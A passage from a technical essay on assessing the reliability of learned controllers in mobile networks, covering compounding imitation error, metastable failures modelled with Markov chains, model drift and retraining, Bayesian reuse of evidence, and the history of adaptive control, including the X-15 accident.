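The proof uses two processes that look the same in the training data, each with its own expert. Each expert keeps its own process stable but would destabilise the other. The learner could stay safe by doing nothing, but then it would not be copying the expert. If it copies the expert, it will destabilise one of the two processes, and small errors will then grow.

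Simchowitz and colleagues constructed this example as a worst case, so it does not mean that a typical xApp will behave this way. They also found that simple imitation works if the expert's data cover a wide enough range of situations, and that controllers that commit to several actions at a time did better in their simulations. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends both measures. Committing to several actions temporarily interrupts the feedback, much like holding a network setting for eight seconds.

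### Learned network controllers in a closed loop

Many learned network controllers use reinforcement learning rather than copying an expert. The controller tries out actions and receives a numerical reward for good results. *AI-Native Open RAN* (2026) describes several such controllers that divide radio capacity among services in working O-RAN software. A controller that learns by acting trains on the situations it creates, which should reduce compounding error. But if it learns in a simulator, those situations include only the delays that the simulator models.

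Wu, Farooq and colleagues (2026) note in *Delay-Aware Reinforcement Learning for O-RAN Control under Stochastic Reward Feedback* that most earlier work used simulators with immediate feedback. When they cut a connection's share of radio capacity to zero on a real test network, its data rate fell only after a delay that varied unpredictably. A controller that ignores this delay attributes results to the wrong commands. The delay also breaks the usual Markov assumption, because the latest measurement and command are not enough to predict the next reward.

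Their solution predicts each delay and matches the reward to the command that produced it. They added this correction to three standard learning algorithms and tested them in simulations with delays modelled on the test network. The correction reduced the number of users with excessive delay by up to 25 per cent. For services that need a response within a millisecond, only the corrected algorithms met that target more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

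The effect can be larger when a controller first meets network delays in use. *CALF* (2026) trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard test problem, and then ran them over a real but poor Wi-Fi connection. Controllers trained with simulated delays and lost messages scored 20.6 per cent lower than in an ideal simulation, while those trained without them scored about 81 per cent lower. Balancing a pole leaves much less room for error than balancing traffic, so an xApp's performance would probably drop less.

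Changes from outside can also take a controller beyond its training data. *ReForge* (2026) compares programs that choose the quality of streamed video as the connection speed changes. A learned program came first on all five sets of network recordings similar to the training data, but on only one of four other sets, which were tested with a different video.

These results affect how an operator can test a controller. Replaying old records is a reasonable way to test the energy-saving xApp, since its choices do not change where people go the next night. Replay is not enough for the traffic balancer, because the records contain only the loads that followed another controller's commands. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) similarly notes that a replay puts a robot back on the recorded path after every mistake, so it hides the mistakes that would have followed. The traffic balancer needs a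 test in which the loads respond to its commands, with the same delays in measurements and commands as on the live network.

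## Markov chains and failures that outlast their cause

Feedback rules out a fault tree but not a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC). However, the chain must have the Markov property, meaning that once the present state is known, the past adds nothing to a prediction of what happens next. Whether a model has this property depends on what the analyst includes in the state.

In the traffic balancer with measurements one step old, an imbalance of 10 points after the surge led once to 10 and once to −2, so the present imbalance alone is not enough to predict the next one. The present and previous imbalances together are enough, since the pair (10, 0) always leads to 10 and the pair (10, 10) always leads to −2.

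### What an availability model leaves out

Models of network availability usually record only which components are up. *Designing Reliable Virtualized Radio Access Networks* (Usubütün, Gomes and colleagues, 2024) presents a typical one for base stations whose processing runs as software on ordinary servers. Each state is defined by the number of servers that are working, the number with crashed platform software and the number with broken hardware, so a group of three servers has ten possible states. If one server does the work while the others stand by, six more states cover the changeover after a failure. All times to failure, repair and changeover are exponentially distributed, and the copies of each application fail independently.

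Engineers have good reasons to choose these states. They can find rates for breakdowns, such as one hardware failure per server every 12 to 33 years and one platform crash every 17 to 70 days. Usubütün and colleagues borrowed these ranges from related fields because nobody had published figures for commercial networks of this kind. The model is also useful for deciding what to improve. With standby servers, adding a third brings little benefit unless the changeover, which takes 30 seconds to ten minutes, becomes faster.

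The state does not include the number of requests in a queue, the number of clients about to retry, the time left on any timer, or anything the control software stores. Leaving these out is harmless if they don't affect how long an outage lasts. They barely affect the outage when a dead server is waiting for a technician, but they do affect how long an outage lasts when a server is overloaded.

### A surge that ends and an overload that does not

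A metastable failure is a degraded condition that sustains itself after its trigger has gone. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple case. One server can handle 10 requests a second on average, and clients send 9.5. A client that gets no answer within 9 seconds resends its request, up to three times. In a simulation, arrivals rose to 20 a second for 200 seconds and then returned to 9.5. The queue was still full 600 seconds later, and the server was doing almost no useful work.

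When 100 requests are in the system, a new one waits about ten seconds, one second longer than its client waits before retrying. The client then sends another copy, but the old copy stays in the queue and the server still processes it. Each request can put four copies in the queue, so 9.5 requests a second can become as many as 38.

The server is up the whole time, so a chain with the states "up" and "down" gives an availability of 100 per cent for the period, although hardly any client gets an answer in time.

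Adding the queue to the state is not enough. If the state is the number of requests in the system and nobody retries, the model is the standard single-server queue. Requests arrive at 9.5 a second and leave at 10, so a long queue shrinks by 0.5 a second. The long-run average is 19 requests, and a queue of 100 returns to that level in under three minutes. Alvaro and colleagues point out that this queue is either stable or unstable, never metastable.

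| State of the chain | What it predicts after the surge |
|---|---|
| Server up or down | No failure |
| Requests in the system | Recovery in under three minutes |
| Requests in the system and requests waiting to retry | The queue may stay full for a very long time |

### A chain with two counts

Alvaro and colleagues recover the behaviour with a CTMC whose state is a pair (u, v). Here u is the number of requests in the system, either in the queue or being processed, and v is the number waiting to retry, which queueing theorists call the "orbit". The model also needs r(u), the chance that a request arriving now will time out. That happens if the server completes no more than u requests in the next 9 seconds. It completes 90 on average, so

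r(u) = Σ (from i = 1 to u) (90^i / i!) × e^(−90)

This chance is practically zero with 50 requests in the system, 16 per cent with 80, 53 per cent with 90 and 86 per cent with 100. The chain then has six kinds of transition.

| Event | Change in u | Change in v | Rate per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request, answered in time | +1 | 0 | 9.5 × (1 − r) |
| New request that will time out | +1 | +1 | 9.5 × r |
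| Server finishes a request | −1 | 0 | 10 |
| Retry, answered in time | +1 | −1 | (v/12) × (1 − r) |
| Retry that will time out | +1 | 0 | (v/12) × r |
| Client gives up | 0 | −1 | v/36 |

The last three rates come from the timeout and the number of retries. A request in the orbit waits 9 seconds on average before it either tries again, which happens three times out of four, or leaves.

Multiplying each change by its rate and adding up the results gives the drift, the average direction in which the chain moves from a given state:

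drift of u = 9.5 + v/12 − 10

drift of v = 9.5 × r − (v/12) × (1 − r) − v/36

The first equation implies that the queue grows whenever more than six requests are waiting to retry. Both drifts are close to zero when about 75 requests are in the system and six are waiting to retry. The chain tends to drift back towards a short queue if it starts slightly below that point, and towards a full queue if it starts slightly above it.

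| In the system | Waiting to retry | Queue drift | Orbit drift | Queue drift with 8 arrivals a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −1.8 |
| 75 | 6 | 0 | About 0 | −1.5 |
| 90 | 15 | +0.8 | +4.0 | −0.8 |
| 95 | 20 | +1.2 | At its limit | −0.3 |

Alvaro and colleagues plot the drift as a field of arrows, which takes milliseconds even for a chain with hundreds of thousands of states. They say the arrows turn at a queue length of around 65 in one place and 100 in another. Their calculated recovery times rise sharply at about 75, which agrees with the equations.

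The server can recover if the operator cuts arrivals to 8 a second, as the last column of the table shows. At that rate, the queue grows only when more than 24 requests are waiting to retry, and the model allows at most 20, so the queue shrinks from every state. A simulation confirmed that the server recovers quickly. The operator has to turn away about one request in six for a while, and can then go back to accepting 9.5 a second.

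### Escape probabilities and eigenvalues

Alvaro and colleagues prove that a full queue eventually drains with probability 1, so the problem is how long that takes. They define metastability using the escape probability, which is the chance that a chain starting in one state reaches some other set of states before returning to its starting state.

Call the state with an empty queue and an empty orbit Low, and the state with both full High. Let p be the larger of the two escape probabilities between Low and High. For every other state, work out the chance of reaching Low or High before returning, and let q be the smallest of these. The chain is metastable if

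(number of states) × p/q

is far below 1. In other words, the chain soon ends up at Low or High from anywhere else, and then rarely crosses from one to the other.

This definition separates metastability from plain overload. At well over 10 arrivals a second, the chain tends toward High from every state, including Low. With the other settings unchanged, the example is metastable only for arrival rates between about 9 and 10.5 a second, or for timeouts between about 5 and 10 seconds.

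The same information appears in the eigenvalues of the matrix of the chain's rates. Ignoring signs, one eigenvalue is always 0, and the closer the next smallest is to 0, the more slowly the effect of the starting state fades. For a single controller that fails at 0.0001 an hour and recovers at 0.125, the two eigenvalues are 0 and 0.1251. The inverse of 0.1251 is about eight hours, so by the next day the starting state hardly matters. In a chain with two metastable states, the second eigenvalue is close to 0, and its inverse is roughly the expected time to cross between them. Alvaro and colleagues find it close to 0 at 9.5 arrivals a second and clearly larger at 8. They can also compute the recovery time directly from a set of linear equations, but these become numerically unreliable around metastable settings, where an operator most needs the answer.

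The two counts are still a simplification. Real timeouts last exactly 9 seconds, but the chain uses average rates, and its uncorrected predictions differ noticeably from the simulator's. To calibrate the chain, Alvaro and colleagues ran 100 simulations from an empty system and 100 from a full one, then adjusted the chain's arrival rate and timeout until its average path matched that of the simulations. The best fit was 9.43 arrivals a second and a timeout of 10.54 seconds. These values correct for what the chain leaves out and are not measurements of the server. The study also treats the simulator as correct, so any errors in the simulator affect the fit.

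So the Markov formalism could represent this failure, and the up-or-down model missed it because of the states it used. Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, are more sceptical of Markov chains. They object that a CTMC has no memory, while the systems that suffer these failures do, and that this memory affects which task runs next. An analyst can add the memory to the state, but the pair (u, v) leaves some of it out. For example, one remedy they propose is for the server to answer new requests before retries, and a chain built on u cannot test this because u counts both together.

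### Components that stabilise themselves and disturb each other

Farahbakhsh and colleagues also explain why such failures arise. In their version of the retry example, the server and its clients both try to recover from a surge. The server works through its queue, and the clients resend unanswered requests. The server's distance from a good condition is its excess queue, and the clients' distance is their excess unanswered requests. Neither side's actions ever increase its own distance, but the clients' retries lengthen the server's queue. The server then spends its time on old copies of requests it has already answered, which does not reduce the number still pending.

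They call such a cycle a metastable fault and prove that, under their definitions, every metastable failure needs one. The fault alone does not cause a failure, because the result also depends on the order of events. If clients wait longer after each unsuccessful attempt, the server has time to clear its queue, the retries stop, and the system recovers even though the cycle between clients and server is still there.

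This account also covers failures that do not look like a steady overload. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident on an unnamed commercial gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A cluster manager program had to keep a minimum number of servers active. Active servers sent it regular signals called heartbeats. When a server's heartbeat stopped, the manager sent that server a sleep command and woke an idle one.

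Some servers crashed, and the rest became so busy that they missed heartbeats. The manager put the busy servers to sleep, which took effect at once, but their replacements needed time to start. The replacements then had to run without the old servers, so they became overloaded and missed heartbeats too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed machines had recovered.

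An ordinary availability model would be misleading for the gaming platform. In the chain for base stations, switching to a standby server ends the outage, whereas switching kept the gaming platform's outage going. The chain also gives each server a failure rate that does not depend on how many others are working.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a new manager that delays each sleep order for longer than the time a server needs to wake plus the time the manager waits for a heartbeat. If waking takes 60 seconds and the manager waits 10, the delay must exceed 70 seconds. The new manager also distinguishes five conditions for each server, including "waking up" and "about to sleep", although active and idle had seemed enough. Using a model of the platform, the researchers prove that the manager always recovers once the crashes stop, assuming that overload ends as soon as enough servers are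 active. They report no trial on the platform itself.

### The price of more states

Each addition to the state multiplies the size of the chain. A system of n components that are each up or down has 2^n states, but if the components are identical, only the number that are up matters. Thirty interchangeable components therefore need 31 states instead of more than a billion. Usubütün and colleagues use this shortcut to reduce the 27 combinations of three servers, each with three possible conditions, to ten.

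Queues take more computation to model. Alvaro and colleagues also model two servers in a row, each with up to 100 requests in its queue and 20 in its orbit. That makes about four million states and a matrix with 16 trillion entries. Nearly all the entries are zero, because each event changes the counts by at most one, so their software can work without storing the matrix. The software calculated that the starting state stops mattering after about ten million seconds, or nearly four months. Their largest analyses took a few hours. In their experience at a large cloud company, models of no more than three servers reproduce many real metastable failures, which suggests that an analyst can often leave out most of the system.

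The analyst has to divide continuous quantities such as load into ranges. Dividing the loads of North and South into 5-point ranges gives 20 × 20 = 400 states. If the measurements arrive one time step late, the state must also include the previous loads, which makes 160,000 states. Adding a third cell to North and South raises that to 64 million.

Wider steps reduce the number of states but weaken the Markov property. With steps of 5 percentage points, loads of 61 and 64 per cent fall into the same state. If the controller acts only above 62 per cent, what happens next depends on a difference that is lost when the two loads share a state. Nuclear engineers build such chains systematically using cell-to-cell mapping, but this method involves the same trade-off.

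### From servers to learned controllers

None of these failures involves a learned controller. The closest evidence comes from servers that run AI agents. An agent resends its whole conversation to a language model at every step. The server avoids most of the repeated work by caching earlier results, but the cache can hold only a limited number of conversations. When a surge fills it, the server has to recompute long conversations from the beginning. Sessions then last longer, so more of them overlap and demand for cache space rises further.

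Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap*, doubled the arrivals at such a server for ten minutes. Over the next hour it served 17 sessions acceptably, compared with 138 without the surge. Here too, the number of active sessions is not enough to define the chain's state. In their simulations, the server found 81 to 93 per cent of a conversation in its cache in healthy runs, but only 26 to 37 per cent after a collapse, even though demand for cache space was similar. A useful chain would also have to represent what is in the cache.

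Huang and Liu (2026), in *Bursts That Outlast Themselves*, compared 12 pairs of runs with identical ordinary traffic, adding a short burst to one run in each pair. In nine pairs only the run with the burst stayed degraded, and the reverse never happened. In two pairs both runs collapsed, so ordinary random variation can also cause a collapse, as it can in Alvaro and colleagues' chain. Limiting new arrivals, which fixed the retry example, restored only one of seven collapsed runs, while suspending sessions the server had already admitted restored all of them within minutes. The right remedy therefore depends on what keeps the failure going after its original cause has gone.

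In these experiments the AI supplies the workload, while fixed rules manage the queue and the cache. A Markov chain that records only whether servers are up should also be inadequate for a learned controller, because it cannot show an overload that the controller helps to sustain. The way the gaming platform's cycle works suggests that a learned controller could also take the cluster manager's place in a similar cycle, but none of these studies measured how often this happens.

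The calculations are harder to carry over to a learned controller. Alvaro and colleagues could write down their rates because four known numbers determine them. A learned controller's rates depend on a function that nobody can read, and they change with retraining. The chain's state may also have to include the controller's memory. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) examines Aurora, a small neural network that decides how fast a computer sends data over the internet. Its input is three statistics for each of the last ten steps, or 30 continuous numbers. Even if each number's range were divided into just ten intervals, a chain would need 10^30 states.

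Amir and colleagues show that some questions can be answered without such a list. They checked whether Aurora always eventually raises its sending rate if conditions stay excellent. Their software searched for two consecutive steps, from any starting point, at which Aurora would fail to do so. It found none, which proves the property for runs of any length. Proving that Aurora eventually slows down if conditions stay poor required sequences of five steps and took about 4.5 hours, even though the network has only 48 hidden neurons.

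These proofs give no probabilities, and they cover only one component under steady conditions. They are similar to showing that the cluster manager or the retrying clients behave sensibly on their own. Both did, and the failures still happened. To rule out a metastable failure, an operator would need to analyse the controller together with whatever it affects.

Learned systems may also have to repair such failures. *SREGym* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that diagnose and fix faults in running software, includes metastable failures, which removing the trigger alone does not resolve. The agents sometimes restored service, but they often misdiagnosed the fault because of surface symptoms. One agent proposed changing a network rule that did not exist and never restarted the programs sustaining the failure.

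An operator can look for metastable failures without listing any states, by using paired runs like those of Huang and Liu. Two simulations of the traffic balancer would receive the same ordinary traffic, and one would also get a ten-minute surge. If the balancer in the surge run is still moving phones back and forth an hour later, the network has a metastable failure that an up-or-down model would miss. The simulation must include the real network's retries, queues and timers, or it will miss the same failures as the Markov chain.

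## Controllers that keep learning in operation

The Markov chains described so far have constant rates. A learned controller's failure rate is constant only while its weights and operational profile both stay the same, and in a mobile network they rarely do for long. Neighbourhoods and phones change, developers retrain the xApp to keep up, and some controllers adjust their own weights as they run.

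| Controller | Failure rate | Matrix of transition rates |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights, steady network | Constant | Constant |
| Fixed weights, drifting network | Changes with time | Changes with time |
| Periodic retraining | Also jumps at each update | A new matrix for each version |
| Continuous learning | Depends on what the controller has met | Markov only if the weights are part of the state |

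### A fixed model in a drifting network

Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, or in the relation it learned. In the formula λ = K × (w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …), a change in the data alters the shares w. For example, new houses at the edge of North would lead to more nights when the only phones in use are there. A change in the relation alters the failure chances p, even if the shares stay the same. For example, if engineers reduce the power of the high-frequency carrier, a pattern of measurements that used to indicate that the other carrier could be switched off safely may no longer do so.

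Suppose that the share of nights with phones only at the edge rises steadily from 2 to 8 per cent over a year, and that the xApp still gives the wrong command on one in ten of them. Its failure rate climbs from one night in 500 to one in 125. The reliability formula now needs the accumulated rate in place of λt:

R(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds)

On average, the xApp would issue 1.8 wrong commands over the year, compared with 0.7 at the original rate. The probability that it issues none falls from 48 to 16 per cent.

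A Markov chain can model a controller that keeps learning if the chain's transition rates are functions of time, because the current state and the time are still enough to predict the probabilities of future states. But the balance equations no longer apply, because the chain never reaches a steady state. The analyst must first forecast how the failure rate λ will change, then solve differential equations.

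### Drift measured in mobile networks

Such a forecast needs measurements, and drift can be fast. *Fast and Accurate Performance Analysis of LTE Radio Access Networks* (2016) used data from an operator with more than 13,000 base stations to train models that predict dropped calls. The accuracy of a model trained on one hour's data fell by 12 per cent when it was used to predict the next hour.

The most detailed recent measurements come from a live 5G test network. In *RANPilot*, Yu, Shen and colleagues (2026) added a cell to the network and compared the subsequent traffic with the data used to train the network's AI models. Eight per cent of the new traffic was unlike anything in the training data. On that 8 per cent, a model that predicts data rates for video streaming was wrong by more than 10 megabits per second, and the videos stalled. A model that detects faults and attacks misclassified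 ordinary interference from the new cell as an attack.

The video model needed 29 minutes of further learning to get back to 95 per cent of its best performance, and the detector needed 20. Training new models from scratch took only a minute or two longer. If the operator counts those 29 minutes as downtime, one new cell uses up more than five years of the downtime allowed under 99.999 per cent availability.

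Yu and colleagues shortened this period by 85 to 94 per cent by training the models in advance on an emulator of the network as it would be after the change. This is a good solution for planned changes, but not for those a harvest crew causes without notice.

Drift is also hard to detect. *From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) tested a model that predicts which customers will leave a mobile operator. The model met its targets for only two monthly shifts of the data. In the second, many more of its warnings were false, and the usual indicators of change in the input data did not explain why. A change in the relation between the inputs and the outcome could cause this, and someone monitoring only the inputs would miss it.

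These models predict or detect but don't control the network, so their error rates are not failure rates for a control loop. But the error rates do show that an operator can't assume that p or w will stay constant over a year or after a cell is added.

### Periodic retraining

The usual response to drift is to retrain. According to *AI-Based KPI Prediction Methods in Future 6G Networks* (2026), specifications from 3GPP, the mobile network standards body, allow a drop in performance to trigger retraining automatically, and O-RAN's slower controller determines when an xApp needs retraining.

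If the controller is retrained on a fixed schedule, the analyst can use one matrix of transition rates until the update and another after it. If a loss of accuracy triggers retraining, the date depends on the controller's recent performance, so the Markov model's state must include whatever the trigger measures.

The new matrix is also unknown until the new version is tested. *Scalable Context-Aware Graph Attention for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Large-Scale Mobile Networks* (2026) compared a fault detector trained on a whole network with detectors trained on single sectors. The number of alarms that both raised, divided by the number that either raised, averaged about 0.5 but ranged from 0.25 to 0.75, depending largely on the random numbers used in training. Two retrainings on the same data may therefore produce controllers that fail at different times.

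Kharchenko, Ponochovnyi and Zemlianko model retraining as a separate state in *Markov's Models of AI Systems Availability Considering Re-learning Processes*, a paper from an October 2025 workshop that was published in February 2026. The simpler of their two models is a continuous-time Markov chain (CTMC) with four states: full operation, degraded operation, failure and retraining.

| Transition | Published rate | Published description |
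|---|---|---|
| Full to degraded operation | 0.01 | Data drift |
| Full operation to failure | 0.005 | Critical failures |
| Degraded operation to failure | 0.02 | Deterioration |
| Full operation to retraining | 0.033 | Planned, once a month |
| Degraded operation to retraining | 0.1 | Reactive, 10 hours |
| Failure to retraining | 0.2 | Reactive, 5 hours |
| Retraining to full operation | 0.5 | Recovery, 2 hours |

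Write P0, P1, P2 and P3 for the shares of time in full operation, degraded operation, failure and retraining. The balance equations give

P1 = 0.01 / (0.02 + 0.1) × P0 = 0.0833 P0

P2 = (0.005 P0 + 0.02 P1) / 0.2 = 0.0333 P0

P3 = (0.033 P0 + 0.1 P1 + 0.2 P2) / 0.5 = 0.096 P0

The four shares add up to 1, so P0 is 1/1.2127, or 0.825. The system counts as available in full or degraded operation, which makes the availability

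1.0833 / 1.2127 = 0.893

This matches the published result, but the rates are in different units. The table in the paper is headed "1/y", yet a recovery rate of 0.5 corresponds to two hours only if it is per hour, and a retraining rate of 0.033 corresponds to once a month only if it is per day. The chain uses both as hourly rates, so the modelled system retrains about every 30 hours instead of once a month.

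Once every 720 hours is 0.0014 per hour. Changing only that rate reduces P3 to 0.0328 P0 and raises the availability to 0.942. The drift and failure rates appear under the same "1/y" heading, so their real unit is uncertain. If they are daily rates too, the availability is 0.995.

| Rates | Availability | Time out of service per year |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 0.893 | 39 days |
| Planned retraining once in 720 hours | 0.942 | 21 days |
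| Drift and failure rates also per day | 0.995 | 2 days |

Kharchenko and colleagues conclude that retraining is the main limit on availability, and recommend doing planned retraining less often or speeding up recovery. In the second row, where planned retraining is monthly, it takes up only 0.24 per cent of the time, compared with 2.9 per cent for failures and 2.6 per cent for the retraining that follows drift and failures.

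In this chain, less planned retraining would give higher availability whatever numbers were used. If planned retraining stopped, availability would rise to 0.945. The drift rate is constant, so a model that finished retraining an hour ago is as likely to start degrading as one that is a month old. Retraining a healthy model therefore takes two hours and achieves nothing. Planned retraining could show a benefit only if the drift rate rose with the model's age.

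The second model in the paper has three copies of these states, with lower drift rates in the later copies to represent what the system has learned. It gives an availability of 0.900, and Kharchenko and colleagues call it more accurate. But the chain only moves forward through the copies, so in the long run it stays in the last one. Solving that copy alone also gives 0.900. The gain of less than 0.007 therefore comes entirely from the lower drift rates they assumed. Correcting the retraining rate changes the result about seven times as much. They had no measured availability to compare with either model.

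A retraining state is still useful because it accounts for time that an up-or-down model ignores. *Exploiting the Availability-Continuity Trade-off in Imperfect Retraining of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) extends this idea with semi-Markov processes, in which the time spent in a state need not be exponentially distributed, and allows for retraining that makes the system worse. The study finds a trade-off between availability and continuity, which is how long the service maintains its performance without interruption. A retraining policy that is best for availability alone may therefore interrupt the service too often.

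### Evidence lost at each update

Monthly retraining is a realistic schedule: *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) describes it as current practice in one system for forecasting computing capacity. Suppose that an xApp runs for 720 hours without a failure and the operator then replaces it. By the 3/λ rule, its record supports only a failure rate below

3/720 = 1/240 per hour

at 95 per cent confidence. That is one failure every ten days. For the energy-saving xApp, which decides once a night, a clean month supports no more than one wrong command in ten nights. Showing one in 500 takes 1,500 clean nights, or the working lives of 50 monthly versions.

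Pooling the records of several versions helps less than it seems to, because it limits only their average failure rate. Twelve versions that each run 720 hours without a failure total 8,640 hours, which supports an average rate below one failure in 2,880 hours. But one of the twelve could still have a rate close to one in 240 hours if the others were nearly perfect, and the thirteenth version could be worse than any of them.

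According to recent guidance, updates can invalidate evidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes this point about retraining, new data and new tools, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a safety claim can lapse without any obvious failure. Neither recommends starting over after every update. The second suggests targeted tests after minor changes and a renewed evaluation after a change in core behaviour. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) suggests that an update may need only local checks if the component still meets the guarantees other components rely on. For example, retraining the xApp does not affect the repair records of its servers.

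For the xApp itself, an operator can compare the old and new versions on the same recorded nights. The new version can be wrong only on nights when the old one was wrong or the two disagree, so

P(new wrong) ≤ P(old wrong) + P(they disagree)

If the old version is wrong on at most one night in 500, and the two versions disagree on one night in 1,000, the new version is wrong on at most three nights in 1,000, or about one in 333. Engineers can then examine the few nights of disagreement to see which version was right. The disagreement rate is an estimate, so it needs to be based on enough representative nights. Like any replay of old records, the method does not suit the traffic balancer.

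Bayesian methods can use a system's record in old conditions as partial evidence about new ones. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, consider a self-driving car that has a clean record in winter and now has to drive in summer. The assessor wants to support the claim that the car fails in at most one in 1,000 summer scenarios. Before seeing either season's record, the assessor is 80 per cent sure, for each season, that the car fails in at most one in 10,000 scenarios. The assessor is also 90 per cent sure that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

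After 200 clean summer scenarios, the most pessimistic reading of these beliefs gives a confidence of 84.4 per cent. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios from the old record raises it to 89.9 per cent, and further winter driving adds almost nothing. The 1,000 winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones.

The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, had already developed a conservative Bayesian method for new software that engineers believe is better than the old. For a retrained xApp, engineers need test evidence for that belief. A higher average score is weak evidence, because the new version may be better on ordinary nights and worse during harvests.

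When an update follows a failure, assessors must decide whether to keep the old test record. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the record, including the failure, and assume the fix changed nothing than to discard the record and restart the test. Suppose the target is one failure in 10,000 hours and the controller fails after 5,000. A fresh start requires 30,000 failure-free hours, while keeping the record requires about 47,000 hours in total, so another 42,000. On this simple calculation, though, a fresh start is stricter if the failure comes after more than about 17,000 hours.

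### Continuous learning

A controller that learns continuously has no fixed version to test. Suppose the traffic balancer adjusts g, the share of the measured imbalance that it removes at each step. Two copies now measure the same imbalance of 10 points and had the same previous imbalance, but one has learned a g of 0.8 and the other a g of 1.2. With measurements one step old, the first will settle down and the second will swing ever more widely. A Markov chain whose state contains only the loads would predict the same behavior for both.

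Adding g to the state makes the chain Markov again. If g can take nine values between 0.5 and 0.9, the 160,000 states for North and South with delayed measurements become 1.44 million, which is still manageable. But a neural network with 1,000 weights, each divided into just ten ranges, would multiply the number of states by 10^1000.

The state in a Markov model may need to include more than the controller's weights. *Multi-grained spatial-temporal feature complementarity for accurate online cellular traffic prediction* (2025) describes a traffic predictor that normally adjusts its weights gently but makes much larger updates when its recent errors suggest drift. Its next update therefore depends on those errors as well as on its weights, so the state should include both.

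Failure-free operating hours are weaker evidence of reliability when a controller keeps learning, because each hour tests a slightly different controller. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* warns that treating test results as independent and identically distributed can make a reliability estimate extremely optimistic.

### The X-15 accident

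Aircraft were flying with self-adjusting controllers by the early 1960s. The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew to the edge of space. Its control surfaces had far less effect in thin air than in dense air, so no single controller setting suited the whole flight. The third X-15 had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, that adjusted its own gain, meaning how strongly it reacted to an error. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky explain in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* that the controller raised the gain until it detected signs of oscillation, then lowered it. Pilots generally rated the MH-96 as good as or better than the fixed controllers on the other two aircraft.

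In *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct its last flight, on 15 November 1967. A minute after launch, arcing in the motor of an experiment disturbed the aircraft's electrical system. Almost three minutes later the aircraft was in a spin. It came out of the spin into an upside-down dive, and the MH-96 began to swing the control surfaces back and forth as fast as they could move. After 17 seconds of this, the aircraft broke up, killing the pilot, Michael Adams.

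The accident began with a component fault, which a fault tree could have included. But Barshi and colleagues attribute the breakup to the oscillations. Engineers had known that the MH-96 tended to oscillate near its maximum gain. Adams had apparently forgotten to switch it off when he took manual control, and switching it off would probably have prevented the oscillations. A probability for "controller oscillates" would have had to depend on the gain, which in turn depended on the preceding minutes of flight.

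Dydek and colleagues simulated the flight, assuming that the electrical fault made one control surface 80 per cent less effective. In their simulation, the MH-96 lost control of the aircraft, while a modern adaptive controller recovered it. Their conclusion that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with modern controllers is too confident, because the 80 per cent figure is an assumption and the simulation did not reproduce every event of the real flight.

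Interest in the idea continued after the accident. NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* describes an adaptive controller for the agency's Space Launch System rocket that borrows from the X-15's.

### Rohrs and the slow drift to instability

By the end of the 1970s, control theorists had proved that several kinds of adaptive controller were stable. The proofs assumed that the designer's equations had the right form, even if some of the numbers in them were unknown. But every physical process has some fast response that the equations leave out. In *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) found that, with such a response present, a persistent disturbance could make the controller unstable with no component at fault.

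In simplified form, the controller changes its gain k at the rate

dk/dt = w(t) × e(t)

where e is the error in the output and w is a measured signal. A regular disturbance from outside shows up in both. If e = a sin ωt and w = c sin ωt, their product averages ac/2, so apart from small ripples

k(t) = k(0) + (ac/2) × t

The gain keeps growing because the controller treats the disturbance as an error that a higher gain could correct. In one simulation, the output seemed to settle into a steady, limited oscillation while the gain drifted until the controller became unstable.

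Rohrs and colleagues found that a smaller disturbance only delays instability. The time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, which fits the formula, since a and c both shrink with that disturbance. If one disturbance causes instability after an hour, one a tenth as large takes 100 hours, and a 50-hour test would miss the instability.

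The controller's chance of failing in the next hour stays close to 0 for a long time and is then close to 1. The failure rate is therefore far from constant, and a long record without failures may mean that the controller is nearer to failing.

The traffic balancer could fail in the same way. Suppose it raises g by 0.0001 whenever some imbalance remains after a correction, which is every time because people keep moving. If the measurements are one step old, the stability limit is 1, and g rises from 0.8 to that limit in 2,000 steps. The loads would look normal for most of that time.

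### Remedies and their conditions

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) describes two main kinds of remedy that theorists developed in response. One keeps the learning rule but requires "persistent excitation", which means the commands must vary enough for the controller to learn the right parameters. In a network, that could mean moving phones between cells only to observe the effect, at some inconvenience to the people using them. The other changes the learning rule, for example by keeping the parameters within set bounds, a technique called projection.

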